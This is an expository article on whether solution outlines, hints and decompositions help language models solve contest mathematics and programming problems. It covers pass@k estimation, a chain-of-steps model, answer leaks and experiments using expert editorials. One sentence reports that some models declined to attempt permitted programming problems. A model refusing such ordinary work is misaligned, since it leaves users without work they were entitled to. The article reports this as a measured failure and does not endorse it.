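# Whether solution outlines let language models solve problems they cannot solve from scratch

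## What an outline, a hint and a decomposition each give a model

A solution outline is a short statement of the main steps of a solution, without the details. Researchers give outlines to large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce words, formulas or code) partly to find out why the models fail at hard problems. A model may fail because it never finds the right idea or because it makes mistakes while working out a good one. A model that keeps failing on its own but succeeds with an outline was probably missing the idea, whereas one that still fails with the outline has trouble working out the details.

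The question also matters in practice. One form of reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding those that end in a correct answer, so a problem the model never solves yields no reward to learn from. A little help can get such training started. People who use models for research also want to know how much of the thinking they must do themselves.

### One problem, four kinds of help

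A school contest might ask for the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 5 divides n³ + 5. Current models don't need help with a problem this small, but it illustrates the kinds of help clearly.

The trick is to write m for n + 5. Then n³ + 5 equals (m − 5)³ + 5, which expands to m³ − 15m² + 75m − 120. The first three terms are multiples of m, so m divides the whole expression exactly when m divides 120. Because n is positive, m is at least 6, which leaves 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 30, 40, 60 and 120. Subtracting 5 from each gives n = 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 19, 25, 35, 55 and 115, which add up to 290.

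| Kind of help | What the model receives besides the problem |
|---|---|
| One-line idea | Look at the remainder when n + 5 divides n³ + 5. |
| Outline | Show that the remainder is the same constant for every n, up to multiples of n + 5. Conclude that n + 5 must divide that constant. List the divisors that are large enough, turn each into a value of n, and add. |
| First quarter of a solution | Let m = n + 5, so that n = m − 5 and m is at least 6. Then n³ + 5 = (m − 5)³ + 5. |
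| List of sub-problems | (1) Write n³ + 5 as a multiple of n + 5 plus a constant. What is the constant? (2) Which positive divisors of it are greater than 5? (3) Subtract 5 from each and add the results. |

A model works from scratch when it sees only the problem statement. A hint is any information about a solution added to the statement, so the first three rows of the table are all hints. An outline is a hint that covers the whole solution but leaves the details open. The one-line idea covers a single step, and the opening quarter gives the start of the solution in full but nothing after it. Hints usually come from a reference solution, which is a solution known to be correct. In programming contests, they often come from the editorial, the organisers' explanation of the intended algorithm.

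A decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. The model answers them one at a time, and someone can check each answer before the model starts on the next. With a hint, the model still has to solve the whole problem and gives one answer at the end.

Neither kind of help carries out the steps for the model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In the example, execution means expanding the cube correctly, listing the divisors without missing 15 or 24, and adding eleven numbers. An outline supplies most of the plan but leaves all of the execution to the model.

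Both ideas go back to work on prompting, the study of how the wording of a request changes a model's answers. Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) had models write out intermediate steps. In least-to-most prompting, from the same year, a model first breaks a question into simpler ones, and in plan-and-solve prompting (2023) it writes a plan and then follows it. In all three, the model produces its own help. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2024), in *Hint-before-Solving Prompting*, had models write their own hint first, which raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Replacing the models' hints with ones from the stronger GPT-4 added another 9 points. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Give me a hint*, tested eleven models on contest mathematics and found that hints raised the average score from 53.6% to 56.2%. Deliberately misleading hints lowered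 it to 46.7%, and models not trained to follow instructions did worse even with good hints. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote those good hints from the question and its final answer, so some of the small gain may come from hints that gave away the answer.

### What "cannot solve" means

A language model generates text partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. An attempt here is one complete try, which papers also call a sample or rollout. A model therefore has a success rate on each problem, and "cannot solve" means "did not solve in the attempts it had, at the length it was allowed".

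The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 40% and pass@100 is above 99%.

In practice, p has to be estimated. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is to make more than k attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a success. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts from ten, and 56 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the formula is a biased method, and here it gives 49%.

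Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts each. Three of their sample problems had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the third would almost certainly fail, making the problem look too hard for the model, but at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

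Extra attempts can let a weaker model outscore a stronger one. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a small nine-billion-parameter model solved 84.0% of a set of computer-terminal tasks when it had 32 attempts at each. The much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with one attempt at each, but it scored higher when both models had 32.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) allows for some problems on which a model's success rate is zero, so that no number of attempts will solve them. A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show whether it has such problems. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half of the problems and never the other half both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

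It is hard to tell whether a model has no chance of solving a given problem or a very small one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems and ran GPT-5 on each another hundred times, but it solved none of them. Even so, if GPT-5 could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, it would still fail all 132 attempts about 88% of the time.

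How much a model can write also affects its score. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch AI's usual cap of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and 29% under a cap of one million. Part of the difference must be luck, because the model hit the lower cap on only 3% of problems.

Experiments with hints can therefore make a worthless hint look useful. Suppose researchers collect the problems that a model failed eight times in a row, add a hint, and allow eight more attempts. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a two-in-three chance of being collected, and the model then has a 34% chance of solving it at least once even if the hint is worthless. A fair test compares the hinted attempts with new unhinted attempts on the same problems, equal in number and length.

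### A chain of steps

A simple model shows why hints and decompositions suit different problems. In this model, a solution is a chain of steps, and the solver gets each one right with some fixed probability, independently of the others. A single wrong step ruins the attempt, so an attempt's chance of success is the product of the step probabilities. The average number of attempts until the first success is one divided by that product. Sinha and colleagues use the same model to show how small errors accumulate over long tasks.

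Problem A has five steps. One requires a rare idea, which the solver finds with probability 0.001. The other four are fairly routine, and the solver gets each right with probability 0.8. Problem B has ten steps, each of which the solver gets right with probability 0.5.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts, from scratch | about 2,440 | 1,024 |
| Whole attempts, with one step supplied (the hard one in A) | about 2.4 | 512 |
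| Tries at single parts, after splitting and with every part checked | about 1,005 | 20 |
| Tries at single parts, with both kinds of help | 5 | 18 |

From scratch, the chance of success on A is 0.001 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.0004. Supplying the rare idea removes the factor of 0.001 and leaves 0.8⁴, about 0.41. With B the same kind of hint removes one factor of 0.5 out of ten. In general, supplying a step that the solver finds with probability q cuts the expected number of attempts by a factor of 1/q. (That is also the thought behind measuring hints in bits: the rare idea in A is worth about ten, a step in B one.)

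If a problem is split into parts and the solver can retry each part until it passes a check, the expected numbers of tries add instead of multiplying. B has ten parts at two tries each, for a total of 20. A needs 1,000 tries for the rare idea and 1.25 for each of the other parts. Each try is also much less work than an attempt at the whole problem. Counted in steps, splitting reduces B from 10,240 to 20 and A from about 12,200 to 1,005, but the solver still has to find A's rare idea by itself.

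So a hint helps most when a problem depends on one idea the model rarely finds, and a checked decomposition helps most when many moderately hard steps must all go right. An outline can do more for B than a hint about one step, because it can guide all ten. If it raised the chance of success on each step from 0.5 to 0.9, the solver would need about three attempts on average. Whether an outline can do this depends on why the steps fail. Naming the right move should help when the solver would otherwise pick the wrong one, but an outline does little to prevent arithmetic errors.

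Epoch AI mentions a problem exactly like B and puts the number of attempts at 709, which gives an even chance of at least one success. The average number needed for a success is higher, at 1,024, because unlucky runs can be very long.

Checks can be spaced several steps apart. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive how much work it takes to check after every k steps and, when a check fails, go back to the last point that passed. Not counting the checks themselves, B takes 20 steps on average when k is 1, 320 when k is 5, and 10,240 when the only check comes at the end. If each check takes a lot of work and errors are rare, it is better to check less often. Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of sixteen arithmetic steps, where the model erred on about 4.9% of steps. According to the formula, the best policy was to check after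 every fourth step, and on a hundred new chains that policy took the least work of those that met the reliability target.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The steps of a real problem are not independent. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, an undated report that the mathematician Naskręcki produced with Claude Code, compares eleven attempts by one language model at a seven-step problem he wrote for FrontierMath's hardest tier. The numbers of attempts that fully found each step were 5, 7, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1. If the steps were independent, those rates would predict one correct solution in about 93,000 attempts. In fact, one of the eleven attempts was correct, and it was the only one to find three of the steps in full. A single success is weak evidence of the true rate, but a gap this large suggests that an attempt that finds one hard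 step is more likely to find the others, perhaps because seeing the deep structure of the problem makes the rest easier. If so, a hint about that structure would help far more than the chain model predicts.

Errors also cluster. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long adding task with the plan supplied, and edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of mistakes. Models did worse on the next turn when the record contained more mistakes. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect, and for them the product rule can be a decent first guess. Zhao and colleagues predicted that GPT-6 Astra would complete 45% of its sixteen-step chains without checks, and it completed 51 out of 100. Its error rate still varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

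The figure of 20 tries for Problem B also depends on checking each part. Without checks, ten parts at 0.5 all come out right once in 1,024 times. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that a chain of dependent parts is never more reliable than its weakest part. A flawed check still recovers much of the loss. By Aksu's rule, passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the check's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. If a check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted part of B is right about 90% of the time and the whole chain about 37% of the time, compared with 0.1% without checks. In machine-checked mathematics, a computer can do this checking almost without error. Elsewhere it may take a person or another model.

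Voting can sometimes replace a check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks into its roughly one million single moves and sampled answers for each move until one led by a set number of votes. Their system completed the whole run without an error. If each sample gives the right answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 99.9% of the time. The method needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, so it would almost certainly choose a wrong answer at the rare step in Problem A.

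A larger problem is that somebody has to find the right parts. In the contest problem above, the first sub-problem asks for n³ + 5 as a multiple of n + 5 plus a constant, which is the one-line idea rephrased as a question. Meyerson and colleagues take the definition of a step as given and explicitly leave the discovery of good decompositions as a separate problem. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distinguish splits that people design from splits that models make, and warn that models may leave out necessary parts or add irrelevant ones. When the person who writes the sub-problems has read the solution, a model's success with them is partly due to a hint. Researchers testing decomposition therefore have to report who split the problem and what they knew.

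### Answer leaks

Help that reveals the final answer is called an answer leak, and it means a correct answer is no longer evidence that the model solved the problem. If the outline for the contest problem ended with the number 290, a model could copy it without working through the rest.

The most common way to keep a hint from giving away the answer is to remove the answer and then search the hint for it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had one model write full solutions and another rewrite them to stop just before the final step. They then searched the rewritten solutions for the answer. It appeared in 19 of 600 solutions to problems from the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and in 158 of 1,760 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When they read these solutions, they found that only 4 of the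 19 and 2 of the 158 stated the answer. In the others, the same characters appeared for a different reason, for instance as an intermediate value.

A text search also misses answers written in another form, such as "half of 580". *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gives a separate language model the correct answer and has it decide whether each hint contains that answer or anything mathematically equal to it. Hints that consist of another model's partial reasoning need a cut-off point, so *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds the earliest passage that states the correct answer. For logic puzzles with a grid to fill in, it also records when each cell first becomes known.

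That last precaution matters because a hint can leave almost nothing to do without stating the answer. A list of the eleven values of n would pass a search for 290, and should also pass a judge told to look only for the final value, though only a sum remains. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions about pictures, includes a test that does not depend on the hint's wording. A model sees the answer options and the hint, but neither the question nor the picture. If it picks the right option more often than it does from the options alone, the hint reveals the answer. Most contest problems have no answer options, so somebody still has to read their hints and judge how much work they leave.

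## Contest programming with expert-written solution plans

Programming contests suit experiments with outlines because the answer to a contest problem is a program, which a model can't copy from an explanation in words. The program must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. Experts have also already written the outlines, in the form of editorials.

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) used editorials to separate failures to find the algorithm from failures to turn it into a working program. They collected 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. Four of the contests belonged to the ICPC, the main programming competition for university teams, and three were midterm exams at the National University of Singapore. Each problem came with its full official tests and an editorial by someone who had set or tested it. They avoided the large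 contest websites to reduce the chance that models had seen the problems in training.

### Three conditions

Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models in three conditions. In the first, the model wrote a C++ program from the problem statement alone. In the second, it wrote its own editorial, without code, and then wrote a program from the problem and that editorial. In the third, it was given an expert's editorial instead. Each model had one attempt per problem in each condition, and a program had to pass every test to count.

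If the expert's editorial is correct and complete, the model no longer has to find an algorithm, so any remaining failure comes from turning the plan into code. The same model codes from the expert's editorial and from its own, with the same prompt, so the gap between the two scores should show how often it lacked a good plan of its own. Each editorial gives one plan for the whole program rather than splitting it into separate functions, and the model uses the first editorial it writes instead of choosing among many.

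### One problem and its editorial

A problem from the 2025 exam, "Arts and Computing Students", shows how much of a solution an editorial reveals. A row of 2N seats forms N neighbouring pairs. Each seat is empty or holds either a computing student (C) or an arts student (A). A student can move only into an empty seat directly beside them. The program must decide whether the students can rearrange themselves so that every computing student shares a pair with an arts student, and if so print such a seating. N can be as large as 200,000, and the program must finish within one second.

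Students can't pass each other, so their order is fixed, and the task is to divide the line into at most N groups of one or two. The groups A, AA, AC and CA are allowed, but C and CC are not.

The editorial gives two solutions. The safer one uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a problem from the answers to smaller versions of it. Let dp[i] be the smallest number of groups that can seat the first i students. Student i can sit with student i − 1 if the two are an allowed group, which takes dp[i − 2] + 1 groups. An arts student can also sit alone, which takes dp[i − 1] + 1. dp[i] is the smaller number, and a seating exists if the value for the last student is at most N.

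In the problem's first example, the six seats are C.AAAC, with a dot for the empty one. The students in order are C, A, A, A and C, and their dp values are "impossible", 1, 2, 2 and 3. Three pairs of seats are available, so the students can be seated as CA, A and AC. A model given this editorial still has to write code that handles the impossible cases, stores each choice, traces the choices back and prints the seats in the right format.

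GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 wrote wrong editorials for this problem. DeepSeek R1 assumed that students could move anywhere. GPT-5 ignored the empty seats and worked from left to right, pairing each A with a neighbouring C as soon as it met one. An expert reviewer gave a counterexample with five pairs of seats and the students AACAACCAA. GPT-5's rule makes three mixed pairs and leaves three arts students alone, so it needs six pairs of seats. Cutting the line into AA, CA, AC, CA and A needs only five. Many human teams had also rushed into a wrong solution that took the first pairing available, according to a note at the end of the official editorial.

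### Large gains from experts' plans, almost none from the models' own

The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a selection of the 19 models. Hadhoud and colleagues ranked the problems in each contest by how many human teams had solved them, and the hardest third contains 29 problems.

| | All: from scratch | All: own editorial | All: expert's editorial | Hardest third: from scratch | Hardest third: own editorial | Hardest third: expert's editorial |
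|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 45.8 | 72.3 | 20.7 | 17.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0 | 31.3 | 59.0 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9 | 45.8 | 43.4 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

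All 19 models solved more problems with the expert's editorial than from scratch. Editorials the models wrote themselves made no difference on average. On the hardest third of problems, the expert's editorial doubled the average score, but the models still failed five times out of six.

The expert's editorials helped strong models much more than weaker ones. With the editorial, GPT-5's failures fell from 27 problems to 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 47 to 23, a drop of about half for each. GPT-4o's failures fell only from 77 to 72, so it evidently lacked more than the idea for a solution.

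Planning and coding seem about equally difficult for GPT-5. It solved 83.1% of the problems with expert plans and 68.7% with its own. If a solution requires both a correct plan and a correct program, and success at one doesn't depend on success at the other, then GPT-5 coded correct plans successfully about 83% of the time and also came up with correct plans about 83% of the time (0.687 divided by 0.831).

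Execution failures here include runs that contained no usable C++, which made up 91 of the 4,731 runs across all conditions. In some of these, the model declined to try or wrote its program in Python. In others, it explained the algorithm but stopped before writing the code. Hadhoud and colleagues also placed each model on the official scoreboards as an extra team, leaving out time penalties. Only a few models averaged above the 80th percentile, even with editorials that the human teams did not have.

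### When a model's own plan hurts

Ten of the 19 models did worse with their own editorial than from scratch. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest drop, from 34 solved problems to 26. One likely reason is the coding prompt, which told models to follow the editorial exactly. This discourages a model from dropping a bad idea when the code starts to go wrong, as it could when working from scratch.

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) compares direct coding with a prompt that makes the model reason step by step first. Out of 315 problems, GPT-4o solved 145 with direct coding but only 116 when it reasoned first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, going from 196 to 200. So requiring a weaker model to plan first can hurt its performance, even when it isn't told to follow a finished plan.

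DeepSeek R1 is the odd case. It solved 24 problems from scratch, 38 with its own editorials and 36 with the experts'. The two-problem difference between the editorials could easily be luck, but the results by difficulty are more informative. In the easiest third, it solved 23 problems with its own editorials and 17 with the experts'. In the middle third, it solved 11 with its own and 15 with the experts'. The experts' ideas probably helped on problems where DeepSeek R1 had none, while on easier ones its own, more detailed explanations were easier to code from. Writing an editorial also gave it an extra round of thinking about each problem, which may account for some of the gain from its own editorials.

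### An expert checks 22 editorials

To check whether the models' plans were at fault, Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert read the editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 wrote for the eleven problems of the 2025 exam. The expert was a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students, and didn't know which model had written which editorial.

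The expert judged 15 of the 22 editorials correct. Twelve of those led to passing programs, two to programs that were too slow, and one to a program that crashed. None of the seven incorrect editorials led to a passing program. Five of them described a wrong algorithm, and two described a correct algorithm that would take too long.

Misreading the problem was rare. In the one serious case, DeepSeek R1 wrote an editorial with an invented condition that ruled out valid solutions. More often, the model interpreted the task correctly but left out something essential. In "Dependency Flood", for example, a program must decide whether a new prerequisite between two courses would make some chain of courses too long. This requires the longest chain leading up to the first course and the longest chain leading on from the second, but GPT-5 tracked only the chains leading up to each course.

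Other errors were purely in the implementation. For a problem called "Keep the Ordering", DeepSeek R1 described the official algorithm correctly, but its program converted numbers to strings at every check and exceeded the time limit.

GPT-5's results here are close to the estimate from its overall scores. Nine of its eleven plans were correct (82%), and eight of those nine became working programs (89%). However, the sample is only eleven problems from one exam, all judged by a single expert. Problem difficulty also confounds the comparison between correct and incorrect plans, because problems that are easy to plan may also be easy to code.

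Hadhoud and colleagues extended the check to all 19 models by having Gemini 3 Pro label every model-written editorial. Gemini agreed with the expert on whether the algorithm was correct for 18 of the 22 editorials. By its labels, a wrong algorithm was the most common fault for most models, but the Claude models more often had a sound approach that was too slow.

### One model plans and another codes

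Because an editorial is ordinary text, one model can write it and another can code from it. Hadhoud and colleagues tested this with three coders (Qwen3-Coder-480B, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-8B) and five planners, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In every pairing, the coder did at least as well as with its own editorials, and often much better.

With plans from the strongest planners, the two larger coders reached much of the planner's score when working alone. In some pairings, the weaker coder turned the plans into working programs more often than the planner did, so it had lacked ideas more than programming skill.

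Some coders also scored higher with another model's editorials than with the experts'. This is surprising because the experts' plans were supposed to be right for all 83 problems, while even GPT-5 must have written wrong plans for some of them. The model-written plans must therefore have been easier to use on many of the other problems. This weakens the expert condition's assumption that a model's remaining failures are all failures to carry out a complete plan.

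### What expert editorials leave out

The experts wrote for students who already knew the standard techniques. Their editorials were consistently shorter than the models' and sometimes left work to the reader. Some omissions don't matter for writing a program. For example, the editorial for "Dependency Flood" states the key rule and leaves its proof as an exercise, but a program needs only the rule, and the editorial includes pseudocode for the hardest part.

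The editorial for "Hungry Piplups" has a more serious gap. Penguins claim numbered icebergs, and a penguin whose iceberg is taken moves along to the next free one. The program has to answer questions about the final positions for any range of days. The official solution stores the occupied icebergs as blocks and combines the blocks from different days. It explains how to merge complete lists of positions, but says only that merging blocks should be similar. The coder has to work out what happens when blocks run into each other and push penguins further along. GPT-5's own editorial spells out a different method. The program goes through the icebergs in order, keeps count of the penguins still waiting for a place, and puts one on each iceberg as long as any are waiting.

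If a model fails such a problem even with the official editorial, the editorial may have left out part of the plan. Results with expert-written plans therefore overstate how much of the difficulty lies in execution rather than in finding the idea.

Some of the remaining execution errors are also easy to repair. In a smaller experiment with four open-weight models, Hadhoud and colleagues kept each model's own editorial fixed and let it revise its program up to five times. The model saw only the verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", not the tests. Revising the programs raised scores more than revising the editorials.

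*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, 2026), a master's thesis with the same main title as the joint paper, split the work of turning an editorial into a program among agents for planning, criticism, coding and debugging, and used a search procedure to improve their prompts. With this system, the score of a 20-billion-parameter model rose from 47.0% to 59.0%. The lower figure matches GPT-OSS-20B's score with expert editorials in the joint paper. A better procedure can thus make up for much of what looks like a lack of coding skill in a single attempt.

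### What one attempt per problem can show

The joint experiment used all 83 problems, not just those a model had already failed, so its average gain is free of the selection effect that can make a worthless hint look useful. But a single attempt can't show whether a model could have solved a problem without help.

The editorials may have made the models somewhat more likely to solve many problems, or they may have let the models solve a few problems that they never could before. Determining which happened would require many attempts at each problem in each condition, with some randomness in the answers, but Hadhoud and colleagues ran many of their models with randomness switched off.

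In the hardest third, Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the 29 problems from scratch and five with the experts' editorials. This is the best sign of problems becoming solvable for the first time, but a model with a 5% chance of solving each one from scratch would still fail all 29 about 23% of the time.

### A human tutor in 2024

An earlier experiment started from problems that models had failed repeatedly. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in a single attempt. It solved 20.2% when it was given similar problems with their solutions and could revise its program after running it on the sample tests.

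The researchers then chose 15 problems that GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 had failed with every method, and gave each model a human tutor who knew the solution. With the tutor, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 and GPT-3.5 still solved none.

Tutors could mention a general concept or data structure, walk through a sample input, or indicate briefly where the code went wrong, but they couldn't name the correct algorithm, point to exact lines, or explain a misunderstanding. The model could write up to five programs in a conversation, only one of which would run against the tests. It had three attempts at each problem.

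Many of the hints were small. On one problem, GPT-4 found the right strategy after the tutor told it not to use a heap, a structure for keeping items in order of priority. Other hints nearly revealed the idea. On "Photoshoot", which involves rearranging a line of cows, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could calculate the number of steps directly from the cows' existing order. GPT-4 then replaced its step-by-step simulation with the intended counting method.

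Shi and colleagues concluded that when two models fail the same problem, one may need only a single correction while the other misunderstands the whole task. GPT-3.5 failed even with the same kind of tutoring, which supports this conclusion and suggests that the tutors weren't simply handing over the solutions.

Solving 13 out of 15 problems is still weaker evidence of new ability than it seems. Thirteen of the problems came from bronze, the easiest of USACO's four levels. The tutor also checked GPT-4's work, reading up to five drafts and objecting to the wrong ones before any of them ran. A fair comparison would give GPT-4 the same number of drafts and a tutor who says only that something is wrong. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the content of the hints.

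### Contest programming in late 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with the models of late 2026. Most of the old problems would probably be too easy for them, since GPT-5, from August 2025, already solved two thirds of Hadhoud and colleagues' set from scratch.

AI systems now beat the best human contestants without expert plans. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

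Part of that success comes from repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 points after special training. It scored 468, enough for a gold medal, with a procedure that generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines them. It had no outline, so a single failed attempt at a problem would have been weak evidence that the model needed one to solve it.

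The newest general models can also find ideas that almost every strong human misses. In November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan tested three of them on a problem from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier, and described the test in an article on the portal NetEase (网易), *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). Of 519 contestants, only the winner had solved the problem, a two-player game with too many possible moves to try one by one. Solving it requires finding a rule that determines which player wins.

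GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after twelve and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after fifteen and a half. Both models found the same rule, which starts by comparing the players' largest pieces and then how many of those each player has. Xinzhiyuan didn't submit the programs to Codeforces, but their answers matched those of a slow, exhaustive solver on ten thousand small cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools in that run, returned no solution. Its output ended with a command to write and run its own exhaustive program to test its guess at the rule.

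## Contest mathematics with the solution revealed by degrees

The programming experiments gave models either the whole editorial or none of it, so those results can't show how much of a solution a model needs. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues revealed solutions in steps of a tenth, from nothing to everything except the answer, and measured how often models of many sizes got the answer right.

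The purpose of revealing part of the solution was to improve forecasts of how well a large model will do. Developers base these forecasts on small models, which fails on a hard test where all the small models score about zero. When given part of the solution, the small models score above zero, and the differences between them become visible.

### Three ways to set the dose

Van Adrichem and colleagues use H for the amount of help, where H = 0 means none. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, so at H = 0.4 it sees the first 40%. Masking hides words at random throughout the solution, so at H = 0.4 the model sees 40% of the words.

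The first problem of the 2025 AIME makes the difference clear. It asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a full solution. A condensed version, stopping just before the answer of 70, has 51 words if numbers and signs count as words:

> In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Since b > 9, b + 7 is 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49. The answer is the sum of these two bases.

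| Help | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Truncation, first 40% | In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b |
| Truncation, first 50% | In base b, 17 is b + 7 and 97 is 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b |
| Masking, about half the words | □ base b, □ is □ + □ □ 97 □ 9b □ 7. Because □ □ 7 = □ □ 7) □ 56, □ + □ must □ □ Since □ > □ b □ □ □ 28 or □ so □ is 21 □ □ Add these □ bases. |
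| Outline, for comparison | Write both numbers in terms of b. Find the constant that the smaller one must divide. Try its divisors. |

The number 56 is the key to this problem. The first 40% of the solution ends just before it appears, and the first 50% includes it. The masked version shows it once by chance, but another random masking could hide every occurrence.

The third method, logit mixing, gives the solver no part of the solution to read. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks high-scoring tokens more often. In logit mixing a stronger model, the teacher, scores the next token too:

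combined score = solver's score + H × teacher's score

Suppose the solver is listing the divisors of 56 above 16. It gives the wrong number, 24, a score of 2 and the right number, 28, a score of 1. The teacher gives 24 a score of 0 and 28 a score of 3. If these are the only options and each is chosen with probability proportional to e raised to its score, the solver alone writes 28 about 27% of the time. This rises to 62% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1.

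H has no upper limit here, and at high values the teacher in effect writes the whole answer. The main teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with the reference solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that at moderate to high values of H, accuracy improved if they ignored the solver's scores. Success with logit mixing is therefore weak evidence of what the solver can do, and truncation and masking are more relevant to the question of outlines.

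### Reference solutions without answers

GSM8K, a set of school word problems, comes with worked solutions. For the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues used the rewritten solutions described earlier, almost none of which still state the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the original solutions for the AIME, and GPT-5.5 wrote those for Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers kept only originals with the right final answer, and collected ten per problem.

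Some of these reference solutions may contain mistakes, since faulty reasoning can still reach the right final answer. The sample from Humanity's Last Exam includes only 176 of the 2,500 questions. It leaves out multiple-choice questions, questions with pictures, and questions for which no correct solution could be produced.

The GSM8K results call for more caution because a masked solution may still show the answer in its last calculation, and a model could score by copying it. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed the line that states the final answer, but they mention replacing the answer elsewhere in the solution only for truncation.

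### Scattered words help sooner than a long opening

The GSM8K tests used Delphi, a series of pretrained models that had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Delphi's twelve training budgets range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). The solvers for the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and the questions from Humanity's Last Exam were Qwen and Gemma models that had been trained further as assistants.

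For every model, accuracy rose smoothly with H along an S-shaped curve, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each level. Accuracy rose steadily across the whole range with masking, but with truncation it barely changed until the model saw most of the solution.

The opening of a solution can still help. In Problem B from the chain model, the solver gets each of ten steps right half the time, so each step supplied doubles the chance of success. Supplying the first five raises it from 0.1% to 3%, a 32-fold gain that would hardly show on a graph. Supplying eight raises it to 25% and nine to 50%, which are much easier to see.

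In the same model, help does more when it is spread across all the steps. If revealing half the words of every step raised each step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75, the solver would succeed 5.6% of the time instead of 3%. Masking seems to do better than that in practice, perhaps because a language model can guess many hidden words from the words around them.

Later parts of a solution can also help more in themselves than earlier parts. In *H²R* (2026), eight models answered questions that each built on two earlier sub-questions. The correct answer to the first sub-question raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the correct answer to the second, which the final question builds on directly, raised it by 8.0.

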